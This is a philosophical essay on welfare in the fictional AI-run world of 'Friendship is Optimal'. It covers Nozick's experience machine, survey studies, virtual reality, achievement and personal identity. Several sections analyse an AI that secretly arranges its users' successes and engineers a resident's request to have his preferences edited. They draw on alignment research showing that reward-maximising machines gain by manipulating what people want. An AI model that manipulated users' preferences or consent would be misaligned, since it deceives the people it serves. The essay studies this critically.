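Nozick considers whether the experience machine's only fault might be that it does nothing for your character. He imagines adding a transformation machine, which turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, as long as you remain yourself. He is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so he concludes that something matters besides our experiences and what we are like. We might also want to make a difference to the world, so he adds a result machine, which produces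 any effect you would have produced and adds your share to any joint effort. He still objects, and is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us".

Equestria resembles each of them in some way. Like the tank, it surrounds people with things that exist only because a machine maintains them. But Nozick later wrote, in *The Examined Life* (1989), that someone on the experience machine would apparently make no choices, whereas David makes them all day. He decides what to practise and has to learn it, and the ponies who talk to him are conscious. He also knows that he uploaded.

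Uploading resembles Nozick's transformation machine, since it gives new arrivals a pony's reflexes and tastes, and residents can later ask for more intelligence or less boredom. Nozick argues only that we wouldn't use such a machine to prepare for the tank, and he doesn't object to the machine itself.

The result machine most closely matches the way Celest-A.I. steers events. Suppose Ruth founds a school and badly wants it to flourish. Celest-A.I. can arrange for a gifted teacher to move to town and for a rich neighbour to take an interest. The school and its pupils are as real as anything else in Equestria, but Ruth may have contributed much less to the school than she thinks.

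Nozick's first two reasons are much weaker here, because residents do things and have characters. The third still applies, because Equestria is entirely artificial. Even so, Ruth can study prime numbers there, which Celest-A.I. didn't invent. Her contact with physics or history is less secure, because she has to trust Celest-A.I. for the evidence.

In 1989, Nozick also considered a machine that gives each person a matching piece of the same illusion. He found this less objectionable than being alone in an illusion, but still objectionable because he wanted reality as well as company.

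### What people choose when asked

Nozick assumed that his readers would refuse to enter the experience machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in one, and that their lives so far had been a computer program plugged into their brains by mistake. He then asked whether they wanted to leave.

De Brigard gave 72 American undergraduates one of three versions, with 24 students for each. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, only 3 wanted to leave. Half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco wanted to leave, as did 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives. In a further version, he added that life outside was nothing like the life participants had known, and 59 per cent preferred to stay. He concluded that people are reluctant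 to leave the life they know, whether virtual or real, and that their refusal to enter Nozick's tank is no evidence that they value reality.

That conclusion is too strong. In its survey of this research, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions only the 13 per cent of students who chose reality when it meant waking up in prison. Over half of those who knew nothing about the life outside chose to give up everything familiar for it, which is hard to explain if reality meant nothing to them. Choosing to stay is not necessarily a bias either. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine would mean losing one's relationships, and Cohen would consider that a good reason to stay.

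In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove as many distractions as he could. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 refused to plug in. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

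In the scenario that Weijers thought fairest, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 per cent recommended the machine, compared with the 16 per cent who said they would enter Nozick's machine.

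*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes only part of the difference to status quo bias: about 16 percentage points came from tidying up the scenario, 12 from asking about a stranger, and only 12 from making neither life the familiar one. In an earlier survey, Boris would make real decisions inside the machine, rather than just feel as if he were making them. That is closer to Equestria, and 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) recommended it. With samples of this size, though, the extra five or six points could easily be due to chance.

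Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone who values both pleasure and reality could still send Boris to the machine, because it offers so much more pleasure. Suppose the machine life contains 100 units of pleasure, while the real life contains 40, plus contact with reality worth another 30. The machine life is better by 100 to 70, even though reality counts for a good deal. If both lives contained 40 units of pleasure, the real life would be better by 70 to 40.

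Rowland therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose the real life. The design was flawed because participants could not answer that it made no difference, though only one of the 73 volunteered that opinion when asked to explain. A worse problem, discussed in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), is that Boris loses no happiness by living the real life. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should therefore choose it, in case reality matters too. The result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

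Much of what looks like attachment to reality may be attachment to other people. In 2018, Weijers offered 140 Americans a machine in which they would meet only imitations of other people, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided. In this group, 68 per cent thought they should accept, although the machine still offered only imitations. Weijers comments that reality "isn't all that good without family". Lars faced a similar choice when everyone else left Earth, but the ponies he met in Equestria were conscious.

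Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the form of the offer matters too. In their study, 29 per cent of respondents would enter an experience machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant, and 89 per cent would take one that improved how well they functioned. The experience pill changes how people feel about the world without replacing it, so the higher figure fits the idea that they want to stay in touch with reality, though it could also be because people are used to pills. The functioning pill is a modest version of Nozick's transformation machine, and its popularity fits his view that we object to the tank. None of the three options involves a new body, so the results provide little evidence about becoming a pony.

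Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers handle this kind of thought experiment better than other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment or added to them, such as one philosopher's "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

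These studies all concern one person's choice. Kelly Inglis came closer to asking about a whole world when she described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides nothing but pure pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent of her respondents, at a Chinese university, thought it a good future to aim for. But the machine offers no friends, projects or surroundings, so a defender of Equestria can agree with the majority.

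### From a choice to a good life

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again argues that status quo bias and fear of risk explain the reluctance to plug in, and adds that people find meaning in virtual places such as Second Life, an online world that its users largely build. Taken together, though, the surveys suggest that most people care about reality to some extent, that many will give it up for a much more enjoyable life, and that their answers depend heavily on who else is there.

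Even if everyone refused the machine, that would be only indirect evidence about welfare. People choose for many reasons besides their own good, and some who refused told Weijers that they had responsibilities to others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that a similar moral concern affects comparisons between two equally pleasant lives, because the real one does some good in the world and the simulated one doesn't. People can also be wrong about what is good for them. The argument from the tank therefore has to claim that the best explanation of why so many of us want reality is that it is good for us. But attachment to family, distrust of machines and habit explain part of that desire, which leaves less for the value of reality to explain.

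Theories of welfare also have different implications for the tank. *The Examined Life* says that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. That makes it an item on an objective list. On a desire theory, it matters only for people who want it. The minority who would love to plug in would then live better in the tank, which most people find almost as hard to believe as the hedonist's conclusion. Heathwood's version of the desire theory, which counts what people believe they have, gives no grounds for objecting to the tank even for the majority, provided they believe inside it that they have the real thing. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, suggests that Nozick's passage may work like a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it.

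### Virtual things that are real

If Ruth does want contact with reality, Equestria can satisfy her only if it is real enough. David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual reality is genuine reality. He thinks we call something real for several reasons, which he puts as questions: does it exist, can it affect anything, is it independent of our minds, is it roughly as it seems, and is it a genuine thing of its kind?

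According to Chalmers, a virtual object is a digital object, a pattern of data in a computer. David's apartment is one. It exists, stops David from walking through the wall, and is still there when nobody is thinking about it. It is also roughly as it seems to David, because he knows he lives in a virtual world and doesn't think the walls contain bricks. Whether a virtual thing is genuine depends on what kind of thing it is. A virtual car isn't a genuine car, but an argument between two friends in a virtual café is a genuine argument.

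*The Virtual Isn't Real (2024)* objects that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. Chalmers can agree that it isn't a genuine tiger, since it may still be a genuine hologram. The paper also argues that virtual food can't nourish anyone's body. This is a serious objection for somebody wearing a headset, but Equestria's residents have no other bodies to feed. The paper's last objection is that virtual worlds depend on machines, which eventually break down. Equestria's residents would die if the hardware failed, but people on Earth depend on the sun, which will also fail, and we don't think this makes their lives unreal.

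Chalmers concludes that a life in a virtual world can be as meaningful as one outside it. Nozick's tank plays back experiences that its user has picked in advance, whereas people in an ordinary virtual world act, choose, and meet one another, and usually know that the world is virtual. The blogger Richard Carrier similarly argues that someone who climbs a virtual mountain has still accomplished a task using abilities they have developed.

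That seems right about the ability, but it doesn't settle whether people get what they wanted. If a woman has dreamed since childhood of standing on Everest, a perfect copy leaves her dream unfulfilled. David doesn't have this problem, because there is no magic on Earth for his to copy. Equestria's magic is therefore as genuine as chess, which also consists only of rules and what people can do within them.

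Chalmers's argument is therefore a good answer to readers who think that nothing in Equestria really happens, but it doesn't answer those who mind that somebody planned it. Truman's town isn't virtual, yet his life there is still a sham. Parts of it fail Chalmers's last two tests, since his wife is an actress and the sky is a painted wall. But his car passes all five, and the producers still decide when he will meet a traffic jam. In a later example without a machine, Nozick imagines a man who takes pride in his art while the critics snigger behind his back, and who is happy with a family that secretly despises him. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, even if they would never find out.

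### Success that somebody planned

Unlike the people in Truman's town, David's made-to-order companions in Equestria are not acting. They like him, even if Celest-A.I. designed them to. It is less clear that passing his magic exams is a real achievement, because Celest-A.I. decides how hard they are, could make them easy at any moment, and aims for him to be satisfied in the end.

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some result. On this account, the difficulty can be artificial. A crossword setter makes the puzzle hard on purpose and could have printed the answers, but that doesn't spoil the solver's success. David's spell can likewise be an achievement, provided that his own competence produced it.

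Celest-A.I. could secretly interfere with that. Suppose David's hand slips during an exam and Celest-A.I. makes the spell work anyway. He then has a certificate and a pleasant feeling but, as with the result machine, he hasn't achieved anything.

Suppose instead that the machine would rescue David if he were about to fail, but never has to. Harry Frankfurt described a similar case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). A man decides to do something, unaware that someone else would have made him decide the same way if he had wavered. Frankfurt argued that the man can be responsible for his action even though he couldn't have done otherwise, because the other person never acted. By the same reasoning, David's success can be fully his own even if the machine would never have let him fail.

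David can't tell the two cases apart. If he passes ten exams and would have passed only seven without help, the seven he earned look the same to him as the three he was given, so he may reasonably doubt all ten. Celest-A.I. could remove the doubt by promising never to interfere in exams, but it leaves so much else out of what it tells people that David would be wise to wonder what the promise covers.

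A machine that knows David's mind completely may not need to cheat. It could search thousands of possible exams and set one that he will fail twice and pass on the third attempt, by his own efforts and to his great delight. Boxing managers do something similar when they choose opponents for a promising fighter. Each of his twenty wins may be real, but his unbeaten record reflects the manager's choices more than his own ability.

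Online chess sites pair players of similar strength, so strong and weak players alike win about half their games. Only their ratings, which depend on the strength of the opponents they beat, show who is better. If Celest-A.I. adjusts every exam so that residents usually pass, David can't judge his skill by whether he passes, but he can judge it by the difficulty of the spells he can cast, which would be lower if he had practised less. Arranged challenges are compatible with real achievement as long as the level a person reaches depends on skill and effort, and the person can find out what that level is.

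Failure in Equestria never has very serious consequences, but many achievements don't depend on that risk. A climber who falls, is caught by her rope and later reaches the top has still climbed the rock herself, although the rope does rule out some kinds of courage, as Kass would point out. Similarly, most people who learn the violin could give it up without harming anyone, and they have still learned to play.

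Failure has to matter when the point of an activity is its effect on someone else. Suppose Ruth becomes a doctor and saves a pony who would die without help. The difference she makes is the number of lives saved with her minus the number saved without her. On Earth, if no other doctor is near, this is 1 − 0 = 1. In Equestria, it is 1 − 1 = 0, even if Ruth shows great skill and the patient is grateful, because Celest-A.I. would step in if she didn't save him, so he is never in danger.

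Celest-A.I. could give Ruth's work some importance by promising not to step in, but then patients would die whenever she made a mistake. Few patients would agree to that to give her a sense of purpose, and creating patients who would agree would raise a worse problem. Ruth could instead do things that matter less but that only she can do, such as keeping her promise to her father. Whether she would miss saving lives depends on what she wants, which Celest-A.I. could also change with her consent.

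## Can a machine make people better off by changing what they want?

Celest-A.I. makes a change like this for Lars. On Earth he had mocked Equestria as too girly and lost his temper when the machine called him by his pony name, Hoppy Times. According to the TV Tropes entry for *Friendship is Optimal*, his first month as a pony is terrible. He then learns that the machine could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed being a pony, and that he would have refused if he had known at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the alteration. The machine stares at him, and he realises that it did. He asks for the edit, gets it, and begins an endless party.

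Whether a request that the machine engineered counts as agreement is a separate question. Lars was miserable because his preferences didn't fit his surroundings. Changing either could have helped, but the machine's rules didn't allow it to give him a human life, so it changed his preferences. A hedonist can easily say that this made Lars better off, because the month felt bad and the party feels good. A desire theorist has to decide whether the machine gave Lars what he wanted or replaced what he wanted with something easier to supply.

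Changing one's own preferences isn't always suspicious. People learn to like olives, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions practising an art form in order to appreciate it better. Someone who does this usually ends up with more to enjoy and loses nothing she cared about. The difficult cases are those in which the new preferences replace old ones or are worth so little that it is unclear why anyone should want them.

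### A drug that is always in supply

Parfit invented a case in which the new preference is worth nothing. He offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong preference for another injection. Neither the preference nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but if you go without for an hour, the preference becomes very painful. That will never happen, because he will give you all the drug you need. The rest of your day will be the same as before.

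On a theory that adds up satisfied preferences and subtracts unsatisfied ones, this makes you better off. Suppose your preference for the injection each morning has a strength of 5, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3. In a year, the injections add 365 × 5 = 1,825 points. Even if your wish not to be an addict is counted again every day, it subtracts only 1,095, which leaves you 730 points better off. Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong, because you have gained nothing and now have to take an injection every day.

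Ignoring every preference that a person would rather not have wouldn't fix the theory. Someone in great pain has a very strong preference for the pain to stop, and would also rather not have that preference. If the theory ignored it, the pain wouldn't count as bad for them. For Parfit, this is another reason to count only global preferences. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. You took the mornings into account when you formed those preferences, so the theory doesn't count the mornings again.

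Counting only global preferences works in Parfit's case because his addict still regrets the addiction. Celest-A.I. would edit out the regret as well, leaving an addict who is glad to be one. The person's global preference would then be against the drug before the injection and in favour of it afterwards, and counting only global preferences doesn't settle which of the two matters.

Parfit suggests a way to compare lives when a person would be content with either. Suppose you could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and you would never regret either choice. If you would be only mildly glad you went to the party but very glad you read the play, he thinks the play gives you the better evening. This is a sensible way to choose an evening, but a machine that can control how glad people are can make any life, including the addict's, come out better in the comparison.

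*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, describes a pill that has this effect on someone who is already happy. The pill would make her abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves, but increase her well-being over her lifetime. The essay argues that taking it could be worse for her if she would prefer to honour her existing attachments. Her case is harder for the machine's defenders than Lars's because he badly needed something to change and she doesn't.

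### Judging one life by two sets of preferences

Suppose Marta, another resident of Equestria, has ten preferences, each with a strength of 10, and her present life meets six of them. Celest-A.I. offers her an edit. She would keep three of those six, lose her other seven preferences, and gain seventeen new ones that are easy to meet. All twenty would then be met. To keep the sums simple, a met preference counts for its full strength and an unmet one for nothing. Assume that the edited life wouldn't meet any of the seven preferences she loses, and that her present life doesn't meet any of the seventeen she would gain.

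| Rule | Unedited life | Edited life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by her earlier preferences | 60 | 30 | Leave her alone |
| Judge by her later preferences | 30 | 200 | Edit her |
| Judge by the share of her own preferences met | 60% | 100% | Edit her |
| Act only if earlier and later preferences agree | 60 and 30 | 30 and 200 | No agreement |

Judging by earlier preferences protects Marta from losing most of what she cares about in exchange for many things she doesn't. But if Celest-A.I. had applied this rule when she was six, it would have spent the rest of her life giving her what she wanted at six. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly objects that tying people to their current values may keep them from experiences that often change values.

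The rule doesn't even stop a machine from changing people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a machine that serves someone whose preferences it can influence. The eight goals they compare for it differ mainly in which of the person's preferences it uses to score its actions. In one example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that scored everything by his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing, however wretched he became.

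If the machine judges by later preferences, it has to leave Derek alone once he hates poetry. However, this rule also lets the machine change the preferences it judges by. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would at first score being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, he scores each further one at +100. If the machine adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total reaches +100 at the third conspiracy theory. If it uses only his final preferences, the total is positive from the first. Giving someone Parfit's drug would also be acceptable under this rule, provided that the addict ended up glad of it.

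People often appeal to later approval, as when a mother makes her son practise the piano and says he will thank her one day. If he does, his thanks are some evidence that she was right, because she couldn't make him feel grateful, and he might have grown up hating music. Marta's 200 points aren't the same kind of evidence, because Celest-A.I. chose the preferences and knew in advance that it could meet them.

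Judging by the share of preferences met seems fairer, since it measures each life by the preferences of the person living it. New preferences that are easy to meet still raise the score, but never above 100 per cent, so the machine gains less by adding them. However, it can also raise the score by removing unmet preferences. If Celest-A.I. deleted the four preferences that Marta's life doesn't meet, her score would rise from six out of ten to six out of six, or 100 per cent, without anything else in her life improving. Suppose one of the four was for her brother to get out of prison. By this measure, deleting her concern for him is just as good as releasing him. Anyone who thinks that unmet preferences are bad, but that creating and meeting new ones adds nothing good, would have to welcome the deletion too. Parfit's drug could also raise Marta's score. If she gains a preference for injections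 with a strength of 50, which is met, and a wish to be cured with a strength of 5, which isn't, her score rises from 60 out of 100 to 110 out of 155, or 71 per cent.

### Acting only where both agree

Requiring agreement avoids many of these results. In the strict version that Carroll and colleagues propose, a machine may act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. From the permitted plans, it picks one that it couldn't improve by one set's standards without making it worse by another's. It would not edit Marta or show Bob conspiracies, but it could still give Marta a taste for jazz if none of the people she might become would object.

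But a machine following this rule will often do nothing. If Marta could be turned into someone who despises medicine, that possible Marta can veto a cure for the real Marta's migraines. Consulting fewer possible selves would make the machine more useful, but someone would have to choose which ones. In Lars's case, the unhappy pony asked for the edit and the contented pony is pleased with it, but the man on Earth would have refused, so the verdict depends on whether he is consulted.

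In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) found a deeper problem, which arises even when everyone consulted agrees. He starts from two seemingly harmless principles. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she has a positive attitude towards it while living it. The second is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she lived, the preferred life is better for her. His example uses only letters and numbers, but it could describe Lars choosing between a life of study and a life of parties.

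| | His attitude to the life of study | His attitude to the life of parties |
|---|---|---|
| If he studies | 0 | −2 |
| If he parties | 8 | 6 |

Lars prefers the life of study to the life of partying by 2 points whichever one he lives, so by the second principle the life of study is better for him. But if he studies, he has no positive attitude towards his life, so by the first principle that life isn't good for him. If he parties, he likes his life, so it is good for him. A life that isn't good for him can't be better for him than one that is, so the two principles contradict each other.

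Bykvist gives up the second principle. He concludes that only how you feel about a life while you are living it matters, not how you would have felt about it from some other life. *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), the later journal version of his paper, describes the conflict slightly differently, as one between the claim that your desires determine what is good for you and the claim that you must prefer what is better for you.

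Bykvist's conclusion helps Celest-A.I., because the unedited Marta's dislike of the edited life would no longer count against it. But it helps less than it might seem to, because he assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, whereas an edit changes them partway through. He also requires a positive attitude, which is more than a preference. Most of us would rather not have a headache, but we don't feel delighted all day that we haven't got one. If every satisfied preference improved a life, a machine could improve Marta's by giving her thousands of preferences against headaches she was never going to have. On Bykvist's account, these would do her no good. The seventeen new preferences help her only if she is glad when the machine meets them.

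Bykvist thinks that a fully informed Marta could decide between her two selves only for preferences that she has on condition that they last. Lars, for example, wants beer tomorrow only if he will still like it then, so he has no reason to insist on it once he knows that an edit will remove his taste for it. But someone who holds honesty as an ideal wants to be honest even in a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty, and telling her that she will stop caring doesn't weaken the preference. So it matters which seven preferences Marta lost. The earlier Marta has little to complain about if they were for foods and hobbies, but if they included honesty or loyalty to her brother, the edit brings about the situation she wanted to avoid.

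### Giving every self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that when our values change over time, we should decide by a weighted average of our past, present and future values. He is writing about how to choose rationally rather than about what makes a life go well, and he allows people some freedom in setting the weights. He also thinks we can owe something to our past selves, especially if we have benefited from their sacrifices.

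If the earlier Marta's preferences have weight *w* and the later Marta's have the rest, the edit is worse only if

60*w* + 30(1 − *w*) > 30*w* + 200(1 − *w*)

which requires *w* to be more than 0.85. The earlier Marta therefore needs over 85 per cent of the vote to keep her own mind. Even 99 per cent isn't safe, because Celest-A.I. could add 300 new preferences instead of seventeen and win again. If each self instead scores a life by the share of its preferences that the life meets, 74 per cent is enough to stop the original edit, and the earlier Marta never needs more than 77 per cent, however many preferences the machine adds.

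Another way to protect the earlier Marta would be to give more weight to preferences she has held for a long time. *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) argues that desire theories misjudge how much fleeting and long-standing preferences matter to welfare. This weighting would favor Marta's original preferences on the day of the edit. But after a few thousand years in Equestria, her new preferences would be far older than the original ones had ever been.

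Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that averaging treats a person as a series of separate selves and ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. Pettigrew's method also works best when nobody else controls who the future selves will be. A woman deciding whether to have children may reasonably give weight to the preferences of the mother she would become, but she has much less reason to do so for a self that somebody designed to tip the average.

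Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story behind a set of scores may change people's judgement of the case, even though the mathematics stays the same. Marta's scores could describe someone who joins a cult, gives up most of what she cared about and comes to love her new routine. They could equally describe someone leaving a cult. Most of us would want to prevent the first change and help with the second, although the scores are identical. If that is right, no rule based only on the scores can be correct, and we also need to know where the new preferences came from or whether the things she now wants are worth having.

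### Preferences cut down to fit

Some preferences are suspect because people form them by adjusting to the options they have. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer minds going without them, but it would be odd to say he got what he wanted.

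Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their own characters, as the Stoics tried to do. The fox runs down what he can't have without noticing what is happening to him, while these people knowingly learn to value what they can have. By this test, Lars is nearer to the Stoics, because he knows about the edit and asks for it, and it makes him enjoy hooves rather than despise hands. The main difference is that the Stoics plan the change themselves.

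Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned about poverty. Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. It found that 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, though the widows were worse off. A government that relied on such answers would spend its money on the men. Nussbaum describes badly undernourished women in India who saw nothing in their condition to complain about until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. For both, the wrong is the hunger and illness, which people's acceptance makes easier to overlook.

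Serene Khader defines the concept more precisely in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She applies it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect the person to give up if she thought about them in better conditions. She doesn't regard people with such preferences as incapable of running their own lives, and she thinks outsiders should work with them to change things.

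The concept counts against only some edits. Suppose a machine doesn't have enough food for a hungry village, so it edits the villagers to want only a bowl of gruel a day. They are content but still thin and weak, and Sen, Nussbaum and Khader would all object. Now suppose that Celest-A.I. gives well-fed, well-educated residents a passion for beetles. The three would not object on this ground, because the residents' circumstances weren't bad and studying beetles is compatible with flourishing. Marta's edit is more like the beetle case than the gruel case, unless the preferences she lost were essential to a decent life.

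Edits also make adaptive preferences harder to detect. The women Nussbaum describes became dissatisfied once they had something better to compare their lives with, and Khader's definition relies on changes like theirs. The edited villagers might still prefer gruel even when offered better food. A critic then can't argue that they would want more if they knew what they were missing. She has to argue that hunger is bad for them even though no experience would ever make them mind it. An objective-list theorist can easily make that claim. A desire theorist can reply that malnutrition will frustrate the villagers' other preferences, such as living to see their grandchildren, but the machine could edit those preferences too.

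Lars did lack an important option when he asked for the edit. The transfer had destroyed his human body, so his main alternatives were to stay miserable or ask to die. A jailer who locks a man in a cell and then offers him a pill that makes him love it may well improve the man's remaining years, but the man's later contentment doesn't excuse the wrong of locking him up. Elster observes that if people are free to choose otherwise, a lack of options can't explain their preference. If Lars could have returned to a human body whenever he liked and had still asked for the edit, there would be much less to object to.

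### Contentment with an altered body

Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) gives critics of Equestria a strong reason not to dismiss all its contented ponies as people who have adapted to their loss. Many disabled people say they are glad to have the bodies they have, and other people often explain this away as an adaptive preference. Barnes replies that this explanation assumes what it needs to prove, because it makes sense to say someone has merely adjusted to a bad condition only if we already have reason to think the condition is bad. Otherwise, we could dismiss anyone's contentment with being different. In a society hostile to gay people, for instance, someone could say that people who are happy to be gay have just made the best of it.

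In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off. It makes some good things harder or impossible but may make others available, and much of the harm comes from how other people treat disabled people. On this view, someone who says that Ruth must be badly off without hands is making a common mistake. He needs to point to something that is going badly in her life, and she can probably reply that it isn't.

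Barnes's argument answers one objection to Ruth's testimony, that nobody could really be content with a body like hers, but it doesn't show that the testimony is reliable. Disabled people reached their views by living in their bodies, usually while plenty of others told them they ought to be unhappy. Celest-A.I. gave Ruth a pony's tastes before she had spent a day as a pony, and it gave Lars his enjoyment directly. If both would have reported contentment whether or not the life suited them, their reports are evidence that they are content, but little evidence of why.

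Barnes also distinguishes having a disability from being made to have one. In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), she argues that it can be wrong to disable someone without her consent even if disabled people are no worse off, because adjusting to a new body is hard and because people shouldn't interfere with one another in this way. Similarly, Lars could truthfully say that being a pony is as good as being human and still resent what he went through to become one.

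### When the measure itself changes

Economists and computer scientists now face a smaller version of the same problem, since recommendation systems and chatbots can influence the preferences they are supposed to serve. Economists call a harm that one party does to another without paying for it an "externality". An example is factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. We can judge how bad the smoke is by how much the neighbour dislikes soot. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, considers a "manipulation externality", in which one party changes the process that forms another's preferences. If the factory could make the neighbour like soot, we could no longer measure the harm this way. Perrier doesn't count changes as manipulation if they come from people's own learning or from public information.

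The longer people live, the more a machine can gain by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a single action permanently changes someone's preferences. They prove that a machine that adds up scores as people give them will make the change if it looks far enough ahead and the changed person would score it higher on average than the unchanged person ever could. Suppose Celest-A.I. can earn 6 points a day from the unedited Lars and 10 from the edited one. Even if it lost a million points by making the edit, the extra 4 points a day would make up the loss in 250,000 days, or about 685 years. That is a tiny part of a life that may last hundreds of millions of years.

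A machine could try to satisfy the preferences people would have had if it had done nothing, which is one of the eight goals Carroll and colleagues consider. This goal allows for preferences that change as people grow up, and the machine couldn't meet it more easily by changing what people want. But people left to themselves sometimes become bitter or cruel, and the machine would have to satisfy what they then want. In Equestria, it is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise, since a worse machine might have taken over. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight goals either encourage influence that people may not want or make the machine too cautious to be much use.

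Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right set of preferences to maximise. They want a general-purpose AI system to behave like a good assistant. It admits that it is unsure what people want, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and lets people's values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. This seems a much better description of a trustworthy helper than any of the four rules. A good assistant would have told Lars about the edit at the beginning and wouldn't have let him be persuaded by a terrible month. But this ideal relies on a distinction between acceptable change and manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet found an obvious way to draw it.

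In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values. They want designers to regulate how AI systems affect all of these over time, so that the changes remain coherent, rest on good information and have people's approval on reflection. Their division helps explain why Lars's edit is less alarming than it might have been. It changed what he enjoys and, to some extent, how he saw himself, but he already cared about money and pleasure. The pill that makes someone abandon the people she loves changes her much more deeply.

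*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more we should require beyond their choices before believing that it benefits them. These requirements include disclosure, measures of well-being that don't depend on those choices, and reversibility. Reversibility is the most useful for Equestria, because Celest-A.I. could restore someone's old preferences for a week, let them keep their memories of life with the new ones, and ask which set they would rather have.

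The answer wouldn't always settle the matter. Bykvist describes a philosopher who could teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. If an edit works the same way, people will want to keep whichever preferences they have, edited or restored. But the test would at least reveal edits that people put up with only because they can no longer remember wanting anything else. Lars's edit would probably pass. His old preferences would bring back the misery of his first month, and he would soon ask for the edit again. Marta would get back a life that met six of her ten preferences, including three that the edit had taken from her, and she might well keep it.

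## Is the altered person the one who was promised the good life?

Giving Marta her old preferences back for a week works as a test only if the same woman has lived with both sets. The comparison of Ruth's two lives depends on a similar assumption. Her score rises from 4 on Earth to 22 in Equestria, but if the pony who wakes up there isn't Ruth, nobody has gained 18 points. In that case, Ruth has died, and somebody else with her memories has started a life that scores 22.

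Being the same person, in this sense, is different from being similar. Two copies of a novel can be exactly alike and still be two books, and a woman of seventy can be very different from the girl she was at seven and still be the same person. When Ruth accepts the offer, she gets a new body, her mind moves from a brain to a computer, and Celest-A.I. edits her tastes a little. Theories of personal identity differ on which of these changes she could survive.

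### A body, a brain and a character

Eric Olson defends the biological view, on which each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism stays alive. In *The Human Animal* (1997), he points out that the animal sitting in Ruth's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth were something other than this animal, two beings would be thinking each of her thoughts. Olson concludes that she is the animal, and therefore that she was once a foetus that couldn't think and would survive an accident that left her permanently unconscious but still breathing.

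On the psychological view, a person survives if her mental life carries on in the right way. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963), Sydney Shoemaker imagines that surgeons mistakenly put Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The man who wakes up remembers Brown's life and acts like Brown, and most people think he is Brown. In *Personal Identity* (1984), Shoemaker describes a society where radiation ruins people's bodies. From time to time, a machine copies each person's brain states into a fresh body and destroys the old one. The people there think they survive this, and Shoemaker argues that they could be right.

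Parfit gave the psychological view a more exact form in *Reasons and Persons*. Ruth today is connected to Ruth last year by each memory, intention, belief and character trait that has lasted. The connection is strong if the number of these links is at least half the number that nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. A chain of strong connections makes an earlier and a later person psychologically continuous, even if they have hardly anything in common. On this view, a later person is Ruth if she is continuous with Ruth and nobody else is.

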